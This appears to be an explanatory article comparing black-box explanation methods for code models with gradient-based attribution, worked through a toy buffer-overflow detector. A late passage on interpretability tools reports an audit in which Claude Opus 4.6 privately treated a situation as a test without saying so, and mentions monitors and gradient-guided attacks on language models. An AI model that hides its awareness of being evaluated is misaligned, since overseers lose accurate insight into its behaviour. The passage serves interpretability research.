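# Black-Box Explanation Methods for Code Models Compared with Gradient-Based Attribution

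## Explaining one output of a code model

A code model is a neural network that takes or produces source code. Some are small classifiers with a single job, and others are large language models that also handle ordinary text. An explanation method is a procedure for finding which parts of an input led a model to a particular output. Two families of methods matter most for code. Black-box methods alter the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. Many of them search for the smallest input that keeps the output or the smallest edit that changes it. Gradient-based attribution uses the network's internals to compute gradients, the rates at which the output would change if each number in the input moved slightly, and turns them into a score for each part of the input.

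### Three tasks

Programmers give each method (a block of code that the rest of a program can call) a name that sums up what it does, and a model can learn to predict the name from the body. In *code2vec*, Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) trained a network to do this on 14 million methods. For a body that copies an array into a new one in reverse order, the network gave the name reverseArray a probability of 77.34% and copyArray 0.74%. The network computes a raw score for every candidate name, then rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A related model, code2seq, builds the name fragment by fragment (*On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, 2020), so it assigns probabilities to fragments rather than whole names.

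Most code models take their input as tokens, such as keywords, brackets, names and pieces of longer names. A parser can also use the language's grammar to represent source code as an abstract syntax tree. In the tree for `strcpy(dst, buf);`, the call is a node, and the function name and two arguments are leaves beneath it. code2vec uses paths between leaves of the tree. Alon and colleagues chose paths because a model that learns from surface text alone must also learn the language's syntax, which takes far more data. The tree is also useful for explanation methods that delete parts of the input, because deleting a branch removes a whole expression or statement, while deleting single tokens can leave code that doesn't compile.

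A vulnerability detector labels a function as vulnerable or benign, often by comparing a risk score with a threshold. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) get the score from a probe, a small classifier they trained on a large language model's activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes). With the open model GLM-5.3-Flash, their detector reached 60.0% accuracy. The test set pairs each vulnerable C or C++ function with a benign version, so random guessing would score 50%. The best agent-based detector they ran on the same model, which reasons over several rounds, reached 59.2%.

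Generating code from a description is the task for which most people now use these models. The model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt x and on everything it has already produced. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product with one factor for each token. For an output of three tokens u, v and w it is

$$P(u, v, w \mid x) = P(u \mid x) \cdot P(v \mid x, u) \cdot P(w \mid x, u, v)$$

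"The output" could mean one token or the whole text, and the choice affects the explanation. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) computed attribution scores for single tokens in a model's answers to 120 general-knowledge questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total score and the question received 25%. The earlier tokens predict the next one well, but the model generated them in response to the question, so it would be wrong to conclude from these single-token scores that the question hardly mattered to the answer.

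### One output, not the whole model

Each method below is used to identify which parts of an input led to a particular output. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) calls such explanations "local", as opposed to "global" accounts of what a model has learned overall.

In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested 68 models on pairs of functions, each made up of a vulnerable function and its fixed version. On their largest set of pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged both versions in 53.3% of cases and got both right in 17.7%. GPT-5.2 flagged both in 81.9% and got both right in 11.1%. For 64 of the 68 models, the two versions received the same answer more often than chance would predict, and Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the verdicts depend on text that both versions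 share. They cannot tell from these results which piece of shared text led to the verdict on any one function, which is a reason to want explanations of individual outputs.

Models score much higher on other tests. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) varied whether the model also received the functions that call the target function or are called by it. They report that Gemini 3 Flash reached an F1 of at least 0.978 on C code (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of vulnerable functions found). But Cichoń and Dmitruk found that F1 mostly tracks how often a model flags both versions of a pair, so a high F1 doesn't show what any given verdict was based on.

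An explanation also has to specify what counts as a part of the input, which can be a token, a statement, a branch of the syntax tree or a phrase in a prompt. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen et al., 2025) groups the tokens of a prompt for a small coding task into the task itself, a condition about upper and lower case, and a definition of which letters are vowels. Scores for these groups are easier to act on than scores for dozens of word fragments. If the vowel definition scores near zero, the developer can check whether the generated code ignores it.

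### What the explainer can reach

A query is one run of the model on one input. With black-box access, the person or program explaining the model can only choose inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the network's weights, activations and gradients. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe a range of "grey-box" arrangements in between. One of these, called score access here, is black-box access plus the probability that the model gives to its output. This probability is very useful for explanation because it can change when the output doesn't. If deleting a line takes a detector from 0.95 to 0.60, the verdict is still "vulnerable", so a method needs score access to detect the change. Commercial services differ in how much access they provide. Lbath and Amini note that their detector cannot run through a provider's interface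 because it needs the activations.

Researchers disagree about how much black-box explanations are worth. Casper and colleagues call them often unreliable, because a method that only modifies inputs can fail to identify the real causal link between input and output. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that black-box evidence can be attributed to the system with certainty, and that other evidence is less conclusive. Both papers are about audits of AI systems in general. Their claims can be reconciled, because a query result is a fact about the model's behaviour even when the cause inferred from a few such results is wrong.

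Black-box and white-box methods can each return either an attribution or a search-based explanation. An attribution gives each part of the input a number for its share in the output. A search-based explanation is an altered input that meets a stated condition, such as being the smallest input that keeps the output. The method of Vitale and colleagues is black-box and returns an attribution. It runs the model on many combinations of prompt parts, measures how similar each response is to the original one, and turns the differences into a score between 0 and 1 for each part. Casper and colleagues list attacks on language models that search over changes to a text, use gradients to decide which change to try next, and return an altered text. A comparison between black-box methods and gradient-based attribution therefore involves two differences, the access to the model and the type of answer,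 and a result that seems to favour one family may come from either.

### The two-call example

A toy detector makes it possible to compare the methods on a case where nothing is hidden. Its input is a function with four statements in C:

```c
char buf[8];        // S1
gets(buf);          // S2
log(buf);           // S3
strcpy(dst, buf);   // S4
```

S1 reserves eight bytes of memory. S2 reads a line of input into them without checking its length, so a long line overwrites whatever lies beyond. S3 records the text. S4 copies it to `dst`, again without checking that it fits. The detector computes

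score = min(1, a + b)

where a is 1 if `gets` is present and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if `strcpy` is present and 0 otherwise. It flags the function when the score is 0.5 or more. Here a + b is 2, the cap brings the score down to 1, and the detector flags the function.

The methods disagree about which call is responsible, even though the whole detector fits on one line. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network with the same structure to illustrate saturation, where the inputs have already pushed the output to its maximum. Similar cases can arise in real code because functions often contain more than one thing that a detector might react to.

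### Three things "why" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "why". *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) uses another model small enough to work through by hand. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. When all three inputs are 1, the sum is 0.6 and the output is 1.

Someone may want to know which inputs were enough to produce that output. If x₁ and x₂ stay at 1, the sum is at least 0.5 whatever the value of x₃, so those two are enough. The pair x₁ and x₃ is also enough, but no single input is enough on its own.

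Another person may want to know which changes to the input would flip the output. Setting x₁ to 0 flips it. Setting both x₂ and x₃ to 0 also flips it, but changing only one of them does not.

Another question is how to divide the credit among the inputs. The Shapley value, one rule for this from game theory, averages what each input contributes over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Starting from all zeros, x₁ changes the output to 1 in four of the six orders, and x₂ and x₃ do so in one order each, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, show that a Shapley value is an average of how much an input adds to the sufficiency of the others. Averaging loses information, so one cannot tell from the three shares alone that x₂ and x₃ can flip the output together.

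Real models need graded versions of these ideas. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines f_S(x) as the model's average output when the input parts in a set S keep their values and random values replace the rest. S is sufficient if f_S(x) is within a tolerance ε of the original output f(x). S is necessary if randomising S alone brings the average output to within ε of its value on wholly random input. A set can be sufficient without being necessary, because the rest of the input may also affect the output. Both definitions depend on the source of the random values, which is harder to choose for code than for a table of numbers.

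The sets of inputs that were enough for the output are nonetheless closely related to the sets that would have to change to alter it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that each minimal set of one kind is a minimal "hitting set" of the other kind, meaning that it shares at least one member with every minimal set of the other kind, and would not if any of its members were removed. In the three-input model, the minimal changes are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. The minimal sets that share a member with both are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, which are the two sets that were enough. In principle, then, a complete list of one kind can be used to derive the other. The proof requires a logical description of the model and an "enough" that holds for every possible value of the remaining inputs. A search that has tried a few hundred altered programs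 can't guarantee this, and it usually returns one set rather than the full list.

Scores agree less well with the other two answers. On income and credit data, Mothilal and Tan found that the features ranked highest by LIME and SHAP, two popular scoring methods, were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the model's prediction. On two of their three datasets, changing features outside the top three flipped the prediction more easily than changing any of the top three. Ignatiev and colleagues report a strong correlation between SHAP scores and their minimal changes, so the disagreement varies. None of this evidence comes from code, but the definitions apply there unchanged.

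### Faithfulness and plausibility

Any explanation can misdescribe the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which people easily confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which for code means how well it matches what a competent programmer would point to.

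Many security engineers would point to `gets` first in the toy function, since no caller can use it safely. An explanation that blamed `gets` for being the worse of the two calls would sound right to them, but it would be unfaithful because the detector's formula gives both calls equal weight. Conversely, if a detector reacted only to the variable name `buf`, a faithful explanation would highlight `buf`. This would look absurd, but it would be useful because it would show that the detector was broken.

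Anyone can check an explanation of the toy detector against its formula, but a real network has no such formula, so researchers use indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these measures rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. The usual measure, fidelity, is how the output changes when researchers remove the highlighted parts of the input or keep only those parts. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, because every explanation simplifies and some input will always show it to be wrong. In practice, they suggest asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for the models and inputs at hand.

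They insist that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who already knew what the model relied on would not need the explanation, so their ratings can only measure plausibility. Vitale and colleagues had 37 professional developers rate their method's explanations for both faithfulness and usefulness, but the favourable ratings are good evidence only of usefulness. Their other experiment comes closer to testing faithfulness. They inserted irrelevant material into prompts, kept the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same, and found that their method gave the inserted parts almost no score. The same caution applies when a model explains itself in words. Lira and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified and explained the vulnerability in 93.6% of cases, but this doesn't show whether the explanations were also right about what produced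 the verdict.

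## Gradients, attention and other readings of the model's internals

### From a gradient to one number per token

Gradients apply to numbers that can change by small amounts, but a token such as `gets` can only be swapped for another token, such as `puts`. A neural network first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training, and then does arithmetic on those numbers. Gradient methods therefore treat the embedding as the input. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) write the gradient as $\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x)$, where $x_i$ is the embedding of token i and $f_c$ is the model's output for class c, such as the risk score for "vulnerable" or the probability of the name reverseArray.

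This gradient has as many entries as the embedding, so the explainer still has to reduce it to one number. Saliency takes its length, also called the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries):

$$\text{saliency}_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \rVert_2$$

Input times gradient multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products:

$$\text{input} \times \text{gradient}_i = \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \cdot x_i$$

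Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to a token. It is never negative, so it can't distinguish a token that raises the risk score from one that lowers it. Input times gradient keeps the sign and estimates how much the token's current value contributes to the output. In a linear model that outputs wx, the gradient is w for every x, but input times gradient is wx, which is 0 when x is 0.

The choice of reduction can matter more than the choice of method. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) combined several tests into one figure between 0 and 1. One of its models was a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) that judged whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On that model, input times gradient got 0.364 when the products were averaged and 0.796 when their L2 norm was used, while random attributions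 got 0.201. On film reviews, averaging did worse than random attributions. The average is the sum in the formula above divided by a constant, so the poor results apply to the standard version of the method. But one of the combined tests was agreement with human annotators, which measures plausibility, so these figures can't settle which reduction is more faithful.

### A saturated score

To differentiate the toy detector, we let a and b take any value from 0 to 1. With both calls present, a + b is 2, but the score is capped at 1. Lowering either one to 0.99 brings the sum to 1.99 and leaves the score at 1, so both derivatives are 0. Saliency and input times gradient are therefore also 0 for both calls. The two methods give `gets` and `strcpy` the same score as the harmless statement S3, although the verdict depends only on those two calls.

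Saturation can also occur at a network's output, where it does less damage than inside the network. Many detectors turn a raw score into a probability p with the logistic function, whose derivative is p(1 − p). At p = 0.999 the derivative is about 0.001, so every gradient becomes tiny, but they all shrink by the same factor and keep their order. Saturation inside the network can reduce the gradients of some tokens to zero and leave others unchanged.

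### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by collecting gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline input x′, a neutral input that stands for the absence of any signal, and runs in a straight line to the real input x. For a single number i in the input, the integrated gradient is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

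where F is the model's output and α is the fraction of the path covered so far. Adding the results over the entries of an embedding gives the score for a token, and adding over tokens gives the score for a statement. The method has a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the baseline input, so each score can be read as a share of that difference.

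If the baseline input in the two-call example contains neither call, then a and b both equal α at fraction α of the path, and the score is min(1, 2α). The derivative with respect to a is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 after that, so its integral is 1/2, and the same holds for b. Each call therefore receives 1/2, and S1 and S3 receive 0. The total is 1, which equals the detector's score of 1 minus the baseline's score of 0.

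Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. With 25 evenly spaced points ending at the real input, 12 lie before the halfway mark, so each call gets 0.48 and the total is 0.96. The shortfall from 1 is the approximation error, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check it and add points if it is too large. They found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

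Completeness also holds along paths other than the straight line. A path that adds `gets` and then `strcpy` gives `gets` the full score of 1 and `strcpy` nothing, and the opposite order reverses the result. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs that play the same role and have the same values. The Shapley value, an average over such stepwise paths, also treats these inputs alike and gives each call one half here, but the two methods can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally. If a detector's score were limited by the weaker of two warning signs in this way, integrated gradients would credit only the weaker sign. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either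 answer is "somewhat subjective".

The method has helped find spurious associations in models. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted questions by the kind of answer they call for. The classifier correctly associated "how many" with a numeric answer, but it also associated the name "charles" with a yes-or-no answer. A code model that reacts to the variable name `buf` has the same kind of fault.

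### DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, also compares the input with a baseline, which they call a reference, but it needs only one backward pass. It replaces each neuron's gradient with the change in the neuron's output from its baseline value, divided by the change in its input. In the toy detector, the sum a + b rises from 0 to 2 and the score rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio at the cap is 1/2 and each call again receives one half.

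Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's output and passes it back layer by layer as relevance, dividing the relevance that reaches each layer among that layer's inputs. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the contributions in every layer add up to the model's raw score for the prediction. An activation function that works on one number at a time passes its relevance back unchanged. If the toy detector's cap is such a function, it passes back a relevance of 1, and the addition a + b divides this equally between the calls.

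The result can depend on how someone wrote the network, though. An equivalent formula for the toy detector is

score = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

With both calls present, the max term is 0 and the score is just the constant 1. The basic LRP rule divides relevance in proportion to what each term adds, so the constant gets all of it and both calls get 0. The two formulas agree for all values of a and b but lead to different explanations, so the rule lacks what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. Integrated gradients has this property because gradients depend only on the function, not on how the network computes it. DeepLIFT gives one half to each call under both formulas here, but Sundararajan and colleagues present another pair of equivalent networks on which its scores differ.

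LRP needs extra rules for the attention and normalisation layers in transformers. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a newer form that computes input times gradient with modified derivatives at the attention and normalisation layers, so the whole calculation takes one backward pass.

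### When the model writes code

A model that generates code chooses each new token separately from the vocabulary, so an attribution method produces one set of scores per output token. Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation*, define each set as one score for each input token and each token already generated. In one of their examples, a model revises a Java method named `setTitle` and writes a call to `setTitle` in the new body. For the `setTitle` token in that call, the high-scoring tokens are `setTitle` and `title` in the source and `void` in the output so far. They describe SHAP as a black-box method, but the variant they ran averages gradients over randomly drawn baseline inputs. That variant needs white-box access, so their results are evidence about a method related to integrated gradients.

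A developer usually wants to know why the model wrote a whole line or function, and the simplest approach is to add up the scores for each generated token. If the scores are gradients of log-probabilities, their sum is the gradient of the whole output's log-probability with the generated tokens treated as fixed, because the output's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Adding gradients of plain probabilities has no such interpretation. Both sums give brackets and semicolons the same weight as the call that matters, so it often makes sense to add scores only over the tokens of interest.

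Treating the generated tokens as fixed hides part of the prompt's influence. Suppose a prompt contains the words "reverse" and "array", and the model generates u and then v. Of the influence on u, 0.9 comes from "reverse" and 0.1 from "array". Of the influence on v, 0.1 comes from "reverse", 0.3 from "array" and 0.6 from u. The direct scores for v rank "array" above "reverse", but most of the influence on v came through u, which depended mainly on "reverse". Including this indirect influence gives "reverse" 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and "array" 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. This correction matters for Nguyen's finding that a model's own earlier tokens outscored the question.

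Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, carry out this calculation for whole outputs. They run any attribution method on every generated token, set negative scores to zero and rescale each token's incoming scores to add up to 1. The scores form a matrix A, with one row for each token that receives influence and one column for each token that exerts it. The total influence over routes of every length is

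$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because influence only runs forward in the text. To explain part of an output, they add the rows of Y for its tokens and read off the columns for the prompt.

They compared the graph with plain addition on fact retrieval, mathematics problems and multi-step questions, using models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. To test fidelity, they removed the highest-scored sentences first and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. The graph outperformed addition in all 80 comparisons in their main results, with average gains of 11% on two of the datasets and 16% on the third. They also measured how evenly the scores covered the sentences needed for a mathematics answer. The graph improved this measure by 40% on average, but with integrated gradients as the underlying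 method, it rose on two models and fell slightly on the other two.

The tests included no code. The method also sets negative scores to zero, so a phrase such as "don't use recursion" may disappear from the explanation if its main effect was to make certain tokens less likely. Walker and Ewetz report that the results get much worse without this step, because negative scores cancel and change sign as they pass along the graph.

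### Baselines and inputs between programs

Integrated gradients explains the difference between a model's scores on two inputs, so its attributions depend on which input is chosen as the baseline. If the baseline for the two-call example lacks `gets` but keeps `strcpy`, it already scores 1, the same as the full function, and both calls receive 0. These zeros correctly show that adding `gets` didn't change the score, but someone who wants to know why the detector flagged the function could easily misread them.

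For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline, which is a possible input and looks empty to a person. Code has no obvious equivalent. For text, they recommend all-zero embeddings. Other options are repeated mask tokens, which Bastings and Filippova mention, and the end-of-sequence token, which Walker and Ewetz used. Shrikumar and colleagues say that the choice should depend on what one wants to measure a difference against, and that averaging over several baselines sometimes works best. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) gives the matching form of completeness, in which the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baselines. The explanation then depends on the set the baselines are drawn from rather than on a single arbitrary input.

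The fixed version of a vulnerable function seems like a good baseline if the two versions can be aligned token by token, but Cichoń and Dmitruk's results imply a drawback. When a model flags both versions with similar scores, the attributions have almost no score difference to explain, so they can reveal little about what triggered the flag.

The path is also open to objection, because the points between an all-zero embedding and the embedding of `gets` correspond to no token, and a model is never trained on them. All of the credit in the two-call example comes from the first half of the path, where the input contains less than half of each call. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the all-zero baseline isn't a valid input for a text model. They argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit of unimportance. This argument supports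 using zero as the baseline better than it supports using the points in between.

How much this can matter is easy to see by changing the detector's formula to

score = min(1, 2a + b)

For real programs, where a and b are 0 or 1, this detector always gives the same score as the original, so no black-box method can tell the two apart. Along the path, however, the sum now reaches the cap at α = 1/3, and integrated gradients gives 2/3 to `gets` and 1/3 to `strcpy`. This split reflects the extra weight that the second detector gives `gets`. Only white-box access can reveal that weight, and it could start to matter after further training. But it has no effect on the output for any program anyone could submit, so the unequal split is misleading as an account of the detector's behaviour on code.

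### Explanations of random networks

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing an explanation method by replacing the model's trained weights with random ones, computing the explanation again and comparing it with the original. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned. In their experiments with image models, plain gradients passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because it produced nearly the same pictures with random weights.

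*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem goes well beyond one method. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper collects reports that feature attribution, classifiers trained on activations and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

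Looking sensible doesn't make an explanation trustworthy, although an explanation of a random network isn't necessarily wrong. A random network still computes something, and input times gradient includes the embedding as a factor, so part of the pattern comes from the input under any weights. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates and test them against explicit alternatives. For a vulnerability detector, one could score the same function under many sets of random weights and take a highlighted line seriously only if its score stands out from those results.

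### Attention as explanation

Each layer of a transformer updates a token's representation with a weighted average of information from the tokens available to it. These attention weights add up to 1, and a model has many sets of them because each layer contains several parallel attention heads. The weights resemble attribution scores. *Follow-up Attention* (2022), which compares how programmers and models explore code, gives two reasons for using them: attention is the transformer's fundamental component, and extracting the weights takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes them.

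Jain and Wallace disputed the use of attention weights as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They shuffled the attention weights that trained text classifiers gave to an input, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that still gave nearly the same prediction, and often found them. If two very different sets of weights give nearly the same prediction, it is hard to argue that either set shows the reason for it.

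Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights imposed from outside don't describe what the trained model would do. They also argue that attention is one of several possible explanations, and that Jain and Wallace didn't establish how much attention normally varies between trained models. Bastings and Filippova note, however, that Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves trained models to find alternative weights and succeeded in one test, which suggests that attention isn't always faithful.

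Much of this early work used small recurrent classifiers, in which random attention weights barely hurt performance. Attention matters far more in translation, where uniform weights degrade the model badly, so the negative results may not fully carry over. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) tests generative language models more directly. It shifts 16–24% of the attention, confirms the shift, and then checks whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction. This tests whether attention affects behaviour, which a correlation between attention and gradients can't do.

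On more practical grounds, Bastings and Filippova see no reason for a developer to prefer attention to gradients for finding which tokens mattered to a prediction. When a later layer computes its attention weights, each token's representation already contains information from other tokens, so a high weight on the closing bracket of `gets(buf)` may reflect information from `gets`. A gradient follows the whole computation from embeddings to output and takes one line of code in common software. Results from Walker and Ewetz are consistent with this view. On their mathematics problems, multiplying integrated gradients by attention weights reduced coverage of the relevant sentences on all four models when they simply added the scores.

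Studies of code models mostly describe what attention looks like. *Beyond Self-learned Attention* (2024) reports that CodeBERT, a 2020 model for source code, puts more weight on certain syntax tokens and statements when its predictions are correct. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, found that the weights alone don't fully describe attention. In Java and Python, CodeBERT's attention matched the code's syntactic structure better when they also accounted for the size of the vectors being averaged. A large weight on a very short vector adds little to the result. Liu and colleagues were wary of the usual practice of averaging attention over all heads and layers, since different heads focus on different aspects of the code.

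Comparisons with human readers don't resolve the matter either. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (2024) describes earlier studies in which a model's attention resembled programmers' eye movements during question answering about code, and another in which the two did not match during code summarisation. Even a consistent match would show only that attention is a plausible explanation.

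### Probes, patching and features

Attributions can show that `gets` mattered, but not how the model interpreted it. A method that reads activations might show whether the network represents an idea such as "nobody checked this length". The simplest such method is the probe, the kind of classifier that Lbath and Amini used to detect vulnerabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) illustrates the idea with a network of three neurons. If the neurons' average activations for the concept of cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35, those numbers define a direction, and one can check how closely other activations point in that direction.

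*Beyond Self-learned Attention* describes research that uses probes to test whether code models represent syntax, structure and meaning. Lbath and Amini's probe did slightly better than an agent running on the same model, which suggests that the activations contain at least as much usable evidence as the agent used in its verdicts. But a probe only shows that a classifier can extract the information, and the model itself may never use it.

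Activation patching tests whether the model uses a given activation to reach its verdict. The researcher runs the model on the fixed version of a function and records an activation, then runs it on the vulnerable version and overwrites the same activation with the recorded value. If the verdict flips, it depended on that part of the network. Saturation can make this method misleading too. In the toy detector, replacing the sum of 2 with 1, the sum from a function without `gets`, leaves the score unchanged. The score drops to 0 only when the replacement sum comes from a function with neither call.

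Both methods require someone to decide in advance what to look for or where to intervene. Researchers hoped to remove this need with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Early features seemed to correspond to clear concepts. But according to Astral Codex Ten, researchers found in 2024 and 2025 that features for one idea also responded to loosely related or unrelated text, and that different teams obtained different features from the same model. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, sparse autoencoders generally did no better than simpler methods.

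Nick Cammarata of Goodfire has since argued that the difficulty was overstated. Treating each side of a neuron's range as a separate unit, he estimates that roughly 90% of the units in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important result but warns against comparing the figure directly with the much lower ones from earlier work.

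Two leading groups have narrowed their aims. Google DeepMind's team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, and Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Lindsey also supports continued work on white-box methods because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their outputs reveal less. The translation tools already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

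*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one such tool, built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward readable or faithful descriptions, but the descriptions still became more informative as training went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without stating this in its output, and the researchers checked these cases with independent methods. For a vulnerability detector, a description might mention an unchecked copy into `dst`, but establishing that the verdict depended on it would still require an intervention such as patching.

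## Finding the smallest input that keeps the output

Changing the input requires only black-box access, but deleting parts of a function by hand and querying the detector each time is slow, and the result can depend on the order of the deletions. Software testers faced the same problem long before code models existed, and most work on program reduction builds on their solution. In program reduction, an explainer removes parts of the input program as long as the model's output stays the same.

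### Delta debugging

In July 1999 the Mozilla browser project had more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had simplified. A report might include a whole web page that crashed the browser, and someone had to cut the page down by hand to find the part that caused the crash. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this work with an algorithm called ddmin, a form of delta debugging. Given an 896-line page that crashed Mozilla during printing, ddmin cut it to a single line, and a second run on that line's characters left only the tag `<SELECT>`.

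Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, justify the approach by defining a cause as an event without which the effect would not have occurred. Confirming a cause therefore requires removing the event and checking whether the effect disappears. They argue that no analysis of the original run, however sophisticated, can replace this experiment.

To explain a code model, one replaces "the browser crashes" with "the model gives the same output". The input is a list of parts, which can be characters, tokens or statements. ddmin then works as follows:

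1. Split the current input into n chunks of roughly equal size, starting with n = 2.
2. Run the model on each chunk alone. If a chunk keeps the output, make it the current input and return to step 1 with n = 2.
3. Otherwise, remove each chunk in turn and run the model on the rest. If the rest keeps the output, make it the current input, lower n by one (but not below 2) and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, double n, up to the number of parts, and return to step 1. If every chunk is already a single part, stop.

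Step 2 shrinks the input quickly when the parts needed to keep the output are close together. If they are scattered across several chunks, no single chunk is enough, so ddmin has to remove chunks instead.

In the two-call example, the parts are the statements S1 to S4, and the test is whether the toy detector flags the function. ddmin needs three queries:

| Query | Statements in the input | Verdict |
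|---|---|---|
| 1 | S1, S2 | vulnerable |
| 2 | S1 | benign |
| 3 | S2 | vulnerable |

Only one statement is left, so the answer is `gets`. If ddmin tests the second half first, it finds that S3 and S4 together are enough, then that S4 alone is, so the answer is `strcpy`.

Both answers are correct. Such an explanation identifies one set of parts that suffices for the output, and other sets may suffice too. It doesn't show that the original verdict depended on those parts. By Cleve and Zeller's definition, neither call caused the verdict on the full function, because removing either one leaves the function flagged. `gets` becomes necessary only once ddmin has removed `strcpy`. A developer who treated the answer as a list of what to fix would replace `gets`, run the detector again and get the same verdict.

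The Mozilla page had the same property, since it contained several `SELECT` tags and ddmin returned one of them. Zeller and Hildebrandt note that you can run the algorithm again on the remainder to look for other causes. In the two-call example, a second run on S1, S3 and S4 returns `strcpy`. However, this finds only sets that don't overlap. In Mothilal and Tan's three-input model, a second run after removing x₁ and x₂ would miss the other sufficient pair, x₁ and x₃.

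### 1-minimal and smallest

The result of ddmin is 1-minimal, which means that removing any single part would change the output. A smaller input that keeps the output may still exist. Suppose a detector flags a function if it contains `gets`, or if it contains both `log` and `strcpy`. If the second half of the function contains the `log` and `strcpy` statements and ddmin tests that half first, it keeps both statements, because neither is enough alone. It then stops, although the `gets` statement alone would also be flagged. Finding the smallest input with certainty can require a query for every subset of the parts, which is more than a million queries for a function of 20 statements.

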